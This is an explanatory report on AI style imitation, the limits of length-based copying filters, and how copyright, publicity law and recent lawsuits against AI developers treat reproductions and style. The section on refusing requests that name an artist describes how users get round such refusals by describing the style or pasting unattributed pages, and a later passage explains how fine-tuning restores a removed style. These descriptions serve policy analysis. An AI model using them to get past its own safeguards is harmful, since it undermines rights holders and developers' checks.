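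Fine-tuning a model to imitate an author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81 per author, while the writers in the study would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the cost of turning raw excerpts into a coherent book.

The fine-tuned models copied very little, which is the most important result for a length limit. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked that no excerpt repeated passages from the training books. They also measured overlap with the originals using ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and scores it from 0 to 1 relative to their length. The scores were between 0.16 and 0.23, which is low because even two unrelated pages of English share many words such as "the" and "and" in the same order. A filter for long copied passages would therefore have blocked little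 in these excerpts, even though most readers found them closer to the author's style than a trained writer's attempt.

ROUGE-L is a weak test for a single copied passage, because copying 40 words in a 450-word excerpt would raise the score by less than 0.1. Fine-tuning can also bring back text that a model memorized earlier. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that models tuned to expand plot summaries in an author's style could reproduce long passages of copyrighted books. Limiting the length of copied text would still help with such a model, but only against those passages.

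The experiment doesn't fully separate style from content. Every writer and model worked from a detailed account of a real excerpt, so the imitations followed its events as well as its style, and some of what readers recognized may have been the original scene. A 450-word excerpt also doesn't test whether a model can plot a novel as the author would. The human competitors were imitators too, so the results don't show that readers prefer the models to Atwood or Rushdie.

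### Imitations of ordinary writers

Famous authors are easier to imitate because models have probably seen their books and much commentary on them. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 100 Amazon product reviewers chosen for their consistent styles. They gave the models writing samples in the prompt, without fine-tuning.

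Gupta and Ishihara scored the imitations with a program that converts a text into a list of numbers representing its style, and measured the distance between each imitation and the samples. Most models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but a check for overlap showed that its reviews reused sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human authors repeat themselves.

A length limit would have prevented much of that reuse, and probably some of the apparent success. This is the main exception to the argument that style survives a ban on copying. A ban stops a model from imitating an author by pasting in the author's sentences, but it has very little effect on a model that has learned the author's habits. Because the distance score alone cannot distinguish these two cases, *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) also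 reports overlap with the author's corpus and treats high overlap as a warning of memorization.

Gupta and Ishihara also found that a reviewer was easier to imitate when that reviewer's own samples closely resembled one another. A style unlike other people's did not reliably make imitation easier or harder.

Specialized systems can imitate style better than general ones. In *HyperStyler* (2026), judges compared a text with a model's rewrite of it in a target author's style and chose the version closer to that author. They chose GPT-5.4's rewrite 47 percent of the time, so on this measure its changes did not help. They chose the rewrite by HyperStyler, a model built for the task, 61 percent of the time. Both results are well below what fine-tuning on complete works achieved, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

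### Refusing requests that name an artist

The simplest safeguard against style imitation is to refuse requests that name an artist. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that developers have made some models refuse to write "in the style of" particular authors. Liu and colleagues describe system prompts with instructions not to mimic living artists.

Such a rule stops the most direct request and takes almost no computation. It would have blocked the instruction that Chakrabarty and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models, because that instruction named the author whose style they wanted. But a user can describe the style instead. To imitate Sally Rooney, they can ask for a story about young people in Dublin, in plain sentences and with no quotation marks around the dialogue. They can also paste in a few pages with the author's name removed and ask for more of the same.

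A rule that covers only living artists would permit the lead sheet in the style of Evans, who died in 1980. It would also permit imitations of Hemingway and Woolf, who were among the 50 authors in the study, while forbidding imitations of living authors such as Atwood and Rushdie.

The rule also blocks requests from people who have good reasons to imitate a style. Writing students learn by imitating authors they admire, and the writers in the study imitated authors for $75 an excerpt. Parodists need a recognizable target, which is why Chakrabarty and colleagues would limit only imitations that aren't parodies. Some artists want to imitate themselves. The musician ALB used Flow Machines to compose a song from 16 of his own, and a rule that checks only for names would have blocked him.

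Developers could instead train a model to avoid imitation by rewarding it for answers that don't resemble a particular author's style. This could also cover requests that describe an author without naming one. Chakrabarty and colleagues warn that such training may not extend to every kind of stylistic imitation. Developers would also have to decide how close a resemblance must be before the model loses its reward.

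### Removing an artist from an image model

A refusal leaves the model's abilities unchanged, but developers of image models can also weaken the connection between an artist's name and the artist's style. One way is to train the model further on prompts that contain the name, until "a garden by Monet" produces roughly the same picture as "a garden". People who download the model then can't restore the style by deleting a filter.

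Removing an artist's style from a model mostly changes how the model responds to the artist's name. The model may still produce the style when prompted with "water lilies in soft, broken brushstrokes, with no outlines", because those words also describe pictures by other painters. A user who has some of the artist's pictures can also restore the style by fine-tuning the model on them.

Removing more than the name would affect other artists. Monet shared his broken brushstrokes and outdoor light with Pissarro and Sisley. If developers trained the model to avoid those features, it would become worse at Impressionism and less useful to a painter who works that way today and wants to use it for sketches.

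### Penalizing characteristic patterns

An operator could also list the patterns that mark an artist's style and use the graded penalty described earlier to make them less likely. For instance, a program trained on the Beatles could use the descending bass line from "Michelle" less often. But the published experiments with that penalty did not include listeners' judgments of whether the music still sounded like its composer.

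It is hard to decide which patterns belong to the artist. A similar descending line appears in "My Funny Valentine", which Rodgers and Hart wrote in 1937, before any of the Beatles was born. Penalizing the line would make the output less like the Beatles, but also less like many jazz standards. The operator could look for patterns that are more frequent in the artist's work than in the rest of the genre. But a corpus of about ten songs, like the Miles Davis corpus, would have too few examples to tell a personal habit from a coincidence.

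Prose writers also share stylistic traits. Sally Rooney typically leaves out quotation marks, but so did Cormac McCarthy. A program that avoided every trait favored by some well-known author would have few ways left to write. It could instead avoid only unusual combinations of traits, but then it would need a way to measure how closely a text resembles each author's overall style.

A style classifier offers such a measure, and an operator could use one to block any output too close to a protected author's style. Gupta and Ishihara tested six programs for comparing styles on reviews by more than 2,000 people. The best one rated two reviews by the same person as more alike than two by different people about 96 percent of the time. A filter that compared each new text with a thousand authors would have a thousand chances to mistake one writer for another, and it would block some people who had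 never read the author they supposedly imitated.

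## How copyright law treats reproductions, derivative works and style

Copyright law doesn't require operators to block imitations of an author's style, because imitating a style is generally lawful. If copying is the only problem, a length limit may seem to solve it. The argument is:

- Copyright protects expression, not style.
- A length limit removes copied expression from the output.
- Therefore, output that obeys the limit does not infringe.

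The premise about style is mostly right. The premise about length is wrong, because courts don't decide infringement by counting matching symbols.

### What a copyright holder has to prove

In the United States, a copyright holder who sues over a copy must prove that the defendant actually copied the work (copying in fact) and took enough of its original expression to make the two works substantially similar.

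*Feist v. Rural* (1991), a Supreme Court case about telephone directories, shows that copying alone does not establish infringement. Feist had used 1,309 listings from a rival's directory, including four fictitious entries the rival had planted to detect copying, so the source was not in doubt. Feist still won, because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and the rival had only put them in alphabetical order.

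Direct evidence of copying is rare, so courts usually infer copying from similarities between the works and from access, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the earlier work. If two works are so alike that coincidence is implausible, a court may infer access as well. The copying doesn't have to be conscious. George Harrison lost a case over "My Sweet Lord" in 1976 because the judge found that he had subconsciously used "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit by the Chiffons.

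Someone who creates a similar work independently does not infringe. In 2022, an English judge cleared Ed Sheeran of copying a short phrase in "Shape of You" from another song, finding only speculative grounds for thinking he had ever heard that song. EU law has the same rule, but the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025) notes that the defendant has to prove independent creation, not just raise it as an abstract possibility.

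If a work is in a generator's corpus, the operator will find it hard to explain a close match as coincidence. Near access-freeness is meant to make such matches about as rare as coincidences. A length limit checks only the works on its list, but this gap matters less in law than it might seem, because a match with a work that neither the model nor the user had access to is a coincidence.

### Comparing the works

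Judge Learned Hand wrote in *Nichols v. Universal* (1930) that protection must extend beyond the literal text, "else a plagiarist would escape by immaterial variations". The case concerned a play and a film, both about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry. Hand pointed out that a play can be described in more and more general terms until the description is only an idea, which other writers may use. He found that the film shared only such general material with the play. He thought nobody could fix the boundary between idea and expression in advance, so an operator who lists plot events to block has no legal formula for how detailed the list should be.

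US courts use different tests for substantial similarity. In New York, federal courts often ask whether an ordinary observer would think one work had been taken from the other. In California, they first separate the works into elements, set aside the unprotected ones and compare the rest, often with experts' help. If enough similarity remains, a jury compares the works as a whole. Copyright can also protect an original selection and arrangement of common elements.

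Under UK law, the test for infringement is whether the defendant took a "substantial part" of the work, and judges look at the quality of that part more than its quantity.

In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on infringement in two disputes over tables and modular furniture. The CJEU's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025) explains that a national court must decide whether the later product reproduces creative elements of the earlier one "in a recognisable manner". It is irrelevant whether the two make the same overall impression. The law firm De Brauw (2025) adds that a designer may follow the same trend or artistic movement, as long as the design doesn't adopt identifiable creative elements of the earlier work.

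### Short passages

None of these legal systems has a minimum length for infringement. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish company printed eleven-word extracts from newspaper articles, each made up of a search term and the five words on either side. The CJEU held that even an extract this short could be protected if it expressed the author's own intellectual creation. A length limit of L = 12 would allow all of these extracts.

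Decisions about short musical passages also vary:

| US case | What the later work shared with the earlier one | Infringement? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924) | An eight-note accompaniment, repeated many times | Yes |
| *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976) | Phrases of three and five notes, repeated in a similar pattern | Yes |
| *Newton v. Diamond* (2004) | Three sung notes over a held flute note | No |
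| *Gray v. Hudson* (2022) | A similar eight-note accompaniment, repeated many times | No |

George Harrison lost the Bright Tunes case. The judge thought each phrase was commonplace by itself but that the pattern of repetitions was highly distinctive. In *Gray v. Hudson*, which concerned Katy Perry's "Dark Horse", the court found that the shared accompaniment consisted only of common musical building blocks.

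Eight notes were enough to infringe in one case but not in another. Courts consider how distinctive the notes are and how the song uses them, and a length limit doesn't measure either.

### How far style is free

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* confirms that copyright does not protect style as a separate element of a work. The main reason is section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which excludes ideas, methods and concepts from protection. The Office also sees a practical problem, since an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from a particular work.

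Stylistic resemblance can still count against a defendant. A federal court in Washington wrote in 2004 that similar writing styles may contribute to the similarity of two works' "total concept and feel", even though copyright does not protect style alone. In 1987, a New York court compared the poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing a Manhattan resident's view of the world. The court treated style as "one ingredient of 'expression'" and found that the poster infringed because it had also copied specific features of the drawing.

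Sobel, whose account of style Chakrabarty and Dhillon quoted, goes further and argues that some of what people call style is sometimes protectable, and that courts regularly protect interests that extend over several works.

The most disputed case is *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), in which an appeals court upheld a verdict that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up". The dissenting judge objected that the decision let Gaye's heirs "accomplish what no one has before: copyright a musical style". The majority denied this and relied largely on procedural grounds. But the jury had found the songs substantially similar, even though much of what they shared was arguably their groove. A musician who closely follows a particular song therefore risks being found to infringe, even though copyright does not protect style.

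### Expression that passes a length limit

Changing the words or notes of a work doesn't necessarily remove the author's expression. In *Stowe v. Thomas* (1853), however, a US court held that an unauthorized German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was not a copy of the novel. In 1870 Congress let authors reserve the right to translate their works, and the present Copyright Act gives them control over derivative works in general.

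The US Copyright Act's definition of derivative works includes translations, musical arrangements, film versions, abridgments and any other form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted." Courts still require the new work to include protected expression from the old one, so a novel that borrows only another novel's theme is not a derivative work.

In the UK, the adaptation right covers a fixed list that includes translations, dramatizations and arrangements of music. Sequels aren't on the list, so the copyright holder has to show that a sequel copies a substantial part of the original. EU law harmonizes the right of reproduction but leaves most rules on adaptation to the member states.

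A length limit misses several kinds of protected material:

- **Characters.** *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015) held that a character has protection if it has physical and conceptual qualities, is consistent enough to be recognizable and is especially distinctive. The character in that case was the Batmobile, Batman's car. An English court reached a similar result in 2022 for Del Boy, the market trader in the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses*, whom a company had put into a dinner show.
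- **Plots.** A theme or stock situation is free, but a detailed sequence of events can be expression, even when someone retells it in new words.
- **Recognizable melodies.** A hook may be shorter than the limit, and a longer tune may pass in another key.
- **Translations and arrangements.** The copyright holder controls both, however few symbols match the original.

Many small borrowings can also infringe when taken together. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), the makers of *Seinfeld* sued over a book of 643 trivia questions about the series. Each question used a small piece of an episode, and only 41 of the questions or their answers quoted dialogue. The court considered all the borrowings together and found infringement. A limit on the length of copied runs would have checked each line separately, without measuring the total amount borrowed.

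Constrained output can therefore still infringe copyright. A length limit reduces one kind of evidence of infringement, and it will often prevent infringement too, because long verbatim copies are the clearest examples. But a work within the limit can contain as much protected expression as one that exceeds it.

### Copying that the law permits

A limit can also block lawful output, because some matching text has no copyright protection. F. Scott Fitzgerald's *The Great Gatsby*, one of the books Cooper and colleagues tested for near-verbatim copying, has been in the US public domain since 2021. Anyone in the US may reprint the whole novel, but a filter that lists every book in the corpus would stop a model from quoting a page of it. US federal statutes and judicial opinions are also free to copy.

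Whether a work is still under copyright may depend on the country. Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* came out in 1926 and is in the public domain in the United States. In the UK, its copyright lasts until the end of 2046, seventy years after the year of her death. An operator that wants to exempt public-domain books has to keep different lists for different countries.

Other copying is lawful because of what the user does with it. US courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: its purpose and character, the nature of the original, how much of the original the user took, and the effect on its market. In judging how much was taken, courts consider the importance of the copied part as well as its length. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a magazine quoted about 300 words from former president Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir of some 200,000 words.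 The Supreme Court rejected the fair use defense, partly because the magazine had taken the heart of the book and published it before the book came out.

Parody has a strong claim to fair use because it needs to remind people of its target. The rap group 2 Live Crew took the first line and the opening bass riff of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for their own version. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody like this could be fair use. A filter that blocks famous hooks would have blocked the part that made the song work as a parody.

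An adaptation that adds new meaning can still infringe copyright. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation for licensing Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The portrait was based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, who also licensed her pictures of Prince to magazines. The court warned that a broader reading of fair use would undermine the copyright owner's right to make derivative works.

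The EU and the UK have lists of specific exceptions instead of a general fair use rule. Both allow quotation under certain conditions. For example, the person quoting must normally name the source and take no more than the purpose requires. A filter that only matches text can't check these conditions.

EU copyright law also has exceptions for caricature, parody and pastiche. The CJEU defined pastiche in April 2026, in a dispute over a song that loops a two-second rhythm sample from the German band Kraftwerk. According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements to engage in a recognizable artistic dialogue with it. The dialogue can be a tribute, a joke, a criticism or an "overt stylistic imitation".

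A work can count as a pastiche even if its creator didn't intend one, as long as someone who knows the original can recognize it as a pastiche. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* reports that commentators welcomed the ruling as a victory for artistic reuse. But the exception doesn't cover plagiarism or concealed imitation, and the court said it is not a catch-all for creative reuse. It would be unlikely to cover a generator that copies part of a song unnoticed and hides the source by changing a few notes.

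### Four outputs

Suppose an operator trains a generator on protected songs and novels and forbids its output from containing any run of eight or more symbols found in them. Each of the following outputs satisfies that rule.

If the generator writes a new song around the seven notes that open the chorus of a hit in its corpus, the hit's presence there is good evidence of access, so the dispute would be about the notes. Anyone may use notes that are part of a scale, but if the seven notes form a distinctive phrase that returns throughout both songs, the copyright holder has a reasonable case in the US, the EU or the UK. Fair use is unlikely because the new song competes with the hit and doesn't comment on it.

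**A transposed melody.** The generator copies a 32-note tune but moves it up a tone, and the filter misses it because it compares only pitches. This is the easiest of the four cases to judge, because listeners would hear the same tune and changing the key adds no defense. US law lets musicians record their own version of a song already on sale without permission if they follow a licensing procedure and pay royalties, but the operator or user would first need to know that the generator had written a cover.

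A generated sequel set thirty years after a recent novel, with the same main characters, may infringe copyright even if it copies no sentences. In 2009, a New York judge blocked publication of a novel about an elderly Holden Caulfield, the narrator of J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. An appeals court sent the case back because the judge had used the wrong standard for an injunction, but agreed that Salinger would probably win on infringement. A sequel or retelling that criticizes the original is more likely to be fair use. In 2001, another appeals court lifted a ban on Alice Randall's *The Wind Done Gone*, which retells *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of an enslaved woman, because it was probably fair use.

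Suppose a generator writes a new song in a known songwriter's style, using the songwriter's favorite subjects, chords and types of melody but no melody or lyric from any one song. This should not infringe copyright. In 2024, a New York appeals court rejected a claim that Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" had copied Gaye's "Let's Get It On", because the chord progression and rhythm they shared were free for anyone to use, even in combination. The risk rises if the output follows one song much more closely than the others, as a jury found "Blurred Lines" did.

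The filter gives all four the same answer, although the transposed melody almost certainly infringes and the new song probably doesn't.

### Should style have protection?

Many artists and authors asked the U.S. Copyright Office to support new rights against imitation. The Authors Guild complained that writers spend years developing a voice, only to find imitations on sale. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, warned that mass replication of an artist's style could reduce the value of the artist's own work. An anonymous artist reported that in November 2023, the top Google result for the painter Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation.

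Human artists have always imitated each other, but supporters of protecting style argue that imitation did less damage when it took time and labor. The experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues supports this argument, since the fine-tuned models were far cheaper than trained human imitators and readers usually preferred the models' excerpts. However, the experiment didn't measure lost sales.

Opponents of a right in style are mainly concerned about what it would cover. The legal scholar Pamela Samuelson argued that a style visible only across several works is too abstract for copyright. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Copyright Office that later artists must be free to build on existing styles. For example, a painter who owned the use of broken brushstrokes could have sued many of the Impressionists.

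The evidence of harm is serious, but a broad right over style would require courts to decide who owns features that many artists share. A narrower law seems more workable. Adobe has proposed a Federal Anti-Impersonation Right, which would let artists sue people who intentionally use AI to imitate their unique personal style for commercial gain. Requiring intent would protect people whose work resembles an artist's by accident, and a prompt naming the artist would be useful evidence of intent. But courts would still have to decide what makes a style unique.

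The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the harm from style imitation deserves remedies but did not recommend a new federal law to protect style. It thought existing laws against deception and unfair competition might be enough, and said it could reconsider if they weren't. Some developers already go further than copyright requires. OpenAI, for instance, designed its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist.

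### Voices, names and likenesses

Rights of publicity, which in the United States come from state law, let people control commercial uses of their identity. The best-known case about imitation is *Midler v. Ford* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial, and when her agent declined, it hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her. Ford had licensed the song, and copyright in a recording doesn't prevent someone from making a new recording that sounds the same. But an appeals court held that California law forbids advertisers from deliberately imitating a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product.

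Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 against Frito-Lay, which had used a sound-alike to advertise Doritos. The jury's award for the imitation of his voice included $2 million in punitive damages.

Both cases concerned advertising, and it is less clear how far such claims extend to songs. Section 114(b) of the Copyright Act allows recordings that imitate the sounds of another. A federal court in Michigan ruled in 2008 that copyright law overrode a publicity claim by the Romantics, a band whose "distinctive sound" a video game had imitated. New York and Louisiana exempt sound-alike recordings from their own laws. The U.S. Copyright Office believes that section 114(b) leaves state voice rights intact and wants Congress to confirm this.

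Publicity rights occasionally protect something close to style. In 1999, a federal court in Texas recognized "performing style" as part of a person's identity, but in 2008 a federal court in New York refused to extend New York's law to a "style of performance". The Copyright Office expects more such claims now that convincing imitations are easy to make.

English law has no general right of publicity, but people can sue for passing off when a misrepresentation damages their goodwill. The singer Rihanna used this claim to stop a shop from selling T-shirts with her picture, because buyers might have thought she had approved them. In 1998, the politician and diarist Alan Clark won a passing-off case against a newspaper that had printed parodies of his diaries under his name and photograph, because readers could believe he had written them. The newspaper could lawfully have imitated his style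 if it had made the real author clear. In the US, the federal Lanham Act provides a similar claim against false endorsement.

Moral rights typically let authors insist on credit for a work and object to distortions of it. Clark also relied on a UK right against false attribution, which would apply to a generated story with a real novelist's name on the cover. In the US, federal moral rights cover only certain works of visual art. None of these rights gives authors control over imitations of their style that don't carry their name.

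Newer laws mostly address realistic copies of a person. In 2024, Tennessee extended its publicity law to voices, including simulated ones. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, would create a federal right in a person's voice and likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on September 30 when its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, brought it to the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

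One difficulty with such laws is how to treat films, songs and satire. Film studios asked the Copyright Office for fixed exceptions so they would know in advance what they could make. The record industry objected that fixed exceptions could protect speech too much and weaken people's rights in their identity. The Office was concerned that a broad exception for expressive works could leave the law powerless against cloned voices in songs, and recommended that courts balance the interests in each case.

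Denmark's government introduced its own bill on October 8, 2026. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would still allow satire, parody and political criticism, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. An earlier draft required consent for imitations and protected people for 50 years after death, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). That draft also covered realistic digital copies of artists' performances (IP Helpdesk, 2026). The government had planned for the law to be in force by July 2026. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hopes it will take effect at the new year.

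## What courts and regulators require of output filters

Neither courts nor regulators have set a general standard for how well an output filter must work. A filter can help a developer show that training was fair use, because it keeps the protected works from reaching the public through the model's answers. Filtering can also be a remedy, when a developer promises to block particular works or a judge orders the developer to block them. Court filings usually call these safeguards "guardrails", a term that also covers system prompts and trained refusals.

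### Clean output as evidence of fair use

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that training language models on books was fair use. Neither judge had evidence that the models gave users long passages from the books.

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned the use of books that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had bought or downloaded from pirate sites. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the authors who sued did not allege that Claude's answers infringed their copyrights, and Anthropic used software to keep infringing material from users. Judge William Alsup called the training "quintessentially transformative", but wrote that the case would have been different if users had seen infringing output. Since nobody claimed that the filter had failed, he didn't have to decide how well it worked.

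Alsup did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. Under the settlement, authors can still sue over Claude's output.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. Mondaq reports that Meta had given its Llama models extra training to stop them from repeating memorized text, and that neither side's expert could get the models to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books.

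Lemley and Cooper could extract the first *Harry Potter* book from a Llama model, but not *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff. J. K. Rowling was not a plaintiff. The 50-word result is therefore better evidence about the plaintiffs' books than about Llama, and a judge hearing a case brought by Rowling might see very different evidence about a model from the same family.

Keeping protected text out of a tool's output does not always make training on that text fair use. ROSS Intelligence trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's summaries of court decisions, but the tool showed users only the judges' own opinions. A judge in Delaware counted this in ROSS's favor when considering how much the company had copied. He still rejected its fair use defense in February 2025, largely because ROSS was building a competitor to Westlaw. A federal appeals court also ruled against ROSS in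 September 2026. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so the decision may not apply to chatbots.

A scorecard by the law professor Contreras (2026) lists rulings on whether AI training is fair use in only these three US cases. None of them involved a generative model that had given users long passages from the plaintiffs' works.

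The U.S. Copyright Office gave filters a similar role in the pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3: Generative AI Training*, released in May 2025. Developers usually copy whole works for training, which counts against fair use. The Office thought this copying should count less if effective limits prevent the model from outputting protected material. The limits it discussed include blocking certain prompts, checking answers before users see them, and training models to refuse. The report doesn't bind judges, and the Office didn't specify what failure rate would still count as effective.

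### The agreement between Anthropic and the music publishers

Music publishers have collected much more evidence of copied output. Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics to about 500 songs, in a case now known as *Concord I*. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers say that when their investigators asked Claude directly for the 499 songs still in the case, it gave exact or nearly exact lyrics to all of them. They say Claude also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct requests.

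Early in the case, the publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would apply until the case ended. They wanted Anthropic to keep its guardrails and to stop training on their lyrics. The two sides settled the first request themselves, and Judge Eumi Lee approved their agreement on January 2, 2025. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) has four main terms:

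- Anthropic keeps its existing guardrails and applies similar ones to new models and products.
- It may change them, provided that the changes don't make them materially less effective.
- If the publishers report that the guardrails are failing, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, either explaining when and how it will fix the problem or stating that it won't.
- The publishers can ask the judge to step in quickly, and she can enforce the agreement.

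The publishers can complain about derivative works as well as copied lyrics, so the agreement covers more than matching text. But its only standard for Anthropic's guardrails is a comparison with those already in place. It doesn't describe them or set a limit on copied words. If the original filter let some lyrics through, a later one could let through about as many without breaking the promise to keep the filter effective.

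Lee rejected the publishers' other request, for a ban on training, in March 2025. Claims Journal (2025) reports that she found it too broad and thought the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025) notes that her decision covered only training, because the agreement had already dealt with output.

A filter can also produce evidence against the company that runs it. The publishers claimed that Anthropic had contributed to infringement by its users, alleging that its guardrails detected requests for lyrics and notified the company each time. Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025. She wrote that, if the allegation was true, Anthropic had "actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*.

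Developers therefore have an incentive not to record blocked requests, since the records could be used against them in court, but without records they can't tell how well the filter is working. That risk has probably fallen since March 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider isn't liable for its customers' infringement merely because it knew of the infringement and kept serving them. The following month, the publishers moved to drop their claims about users' infringement.

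### Three lyrics cases before one judge

Fortune (2026) counted five music copyright suits against Anthropic by September 2026. Judge Lee is hearing three that raise different questions about filters.

| Case | Works | Question about output | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Concord I* (October 2023) | 499 songs | Are copied, mixed and newly written lyrics fair use? | Hearings on October 21 and 30, 2026 |
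| *Concord II* (January 2026) | More than 20,000 songs | Can publishers sue over output without giving an example? | Dismissal on November 4, 2026, with permission to amend |
| *BMG v. Anthropic* (March 2026) | 493 songs | Do examples from 2023 support a claim about later models? | Hearing due on February 24, 2027 |

In *Concord I*, both sides have asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial. The publishers argue that copying lyrics into an answer can't be fair use, and quote testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models "shouldn't output copyrighted content". PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports their further claim that Anthropic introduced copyright guardrails only after they sued.

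Anthropic disputes this history. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company argues that it has long had guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them. It also argues that the person who writes a prompt is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the answers in evidence. The publishers reply that giving a copy to an investigator is still infringement.

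The investigators' results can show that the guardrails failed, but not how often ordinary users received lyrics. Someone who asks for 499 songs one after another is looking for failures, much as a researcher does in a memorization test. The rate at which ordinary users received lyrics may not matter for a single infringing copy, but it matters for judging the filter.

At the first October hearing, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defense of its training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that nine days later she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. She had not ruled by the end of October.

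Those categories matter for any future standard. A length limit could catch a song that Claude repeats in full, and perhaps a mash-up of long passages. It would not catch new lyrics, which the publishers also want Lee to count against Anthropic.

*Concord II* mainly concerns pirated copies. The publishers allege that Anthropic used file-sharing software to download their lyrics from pirate libraries, and they want more than $3 billion. They also say that Claude still reproduces their lyrics. In August 2026, Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the claim about output because the complaint did not contain "even a single example", as Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) reports. MLex's *Anthropic says music publishers still can't show copyright infringement in US case* (2026) adds that the company found the lack of an example especially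 telling because the publishers had acknowledged that it had improved its guardrails.

On November 4, Lee dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims about piracy and training, so the ruling does not establish that either was lawful.

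BMG's case raises a similar problem of proof. Anthropic argues that all six of BMG's examples come from a 2023 investigation for *Concord I*, and that BMG concedes that later models have stronger guardrails. PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants the output claim dismissed for every model released after the *Concord I* complaint.

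If Lee accepts this argument, a developer that improves its filter would be liable only for the period before the improvement. That seems a reasonable reward for preventing copies, but copyright holders would have to find a failure in each new generation of models.

The suits also accuse Anthropic of removing copyright notices, which a separate US law forbids in some circumstances. Programmers made a similar claim about GitHub Copilot, and a federal appeals court rejected it in September 2026. According to PayAuthors, the court treated a model's outputs as new works, from which nobody had removed a notice. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling in *Concord I* the next day. The decision gives developers less legal reason to show the source and license of matching code, as Copilot does.

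### Lyrics, photographs and news in Europe

A German ruling goes further than any of the US ones. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics to nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to short, simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics in their weights and that ChatGPT's answers were infringing copies too.

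The court rejected OpenAI's argument that responsibility for an answer lies with the user who prompted it. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and run the service, while the users had only asked for a song by name. The court also found the original lyrics recognizable even in answers that contained mistakes.

An output filter would satisfy only part of this judgment, because the lyrics would remain in the model's weights even if no user ever saw them. The court also held that the German exception for text and data mining did not cover memorized lyrics. To comply with the whole ruling, a developer would have to train a model that didn't memorize the songs, remove them from an existing model, or buy a license. The judgment was open to appeal.

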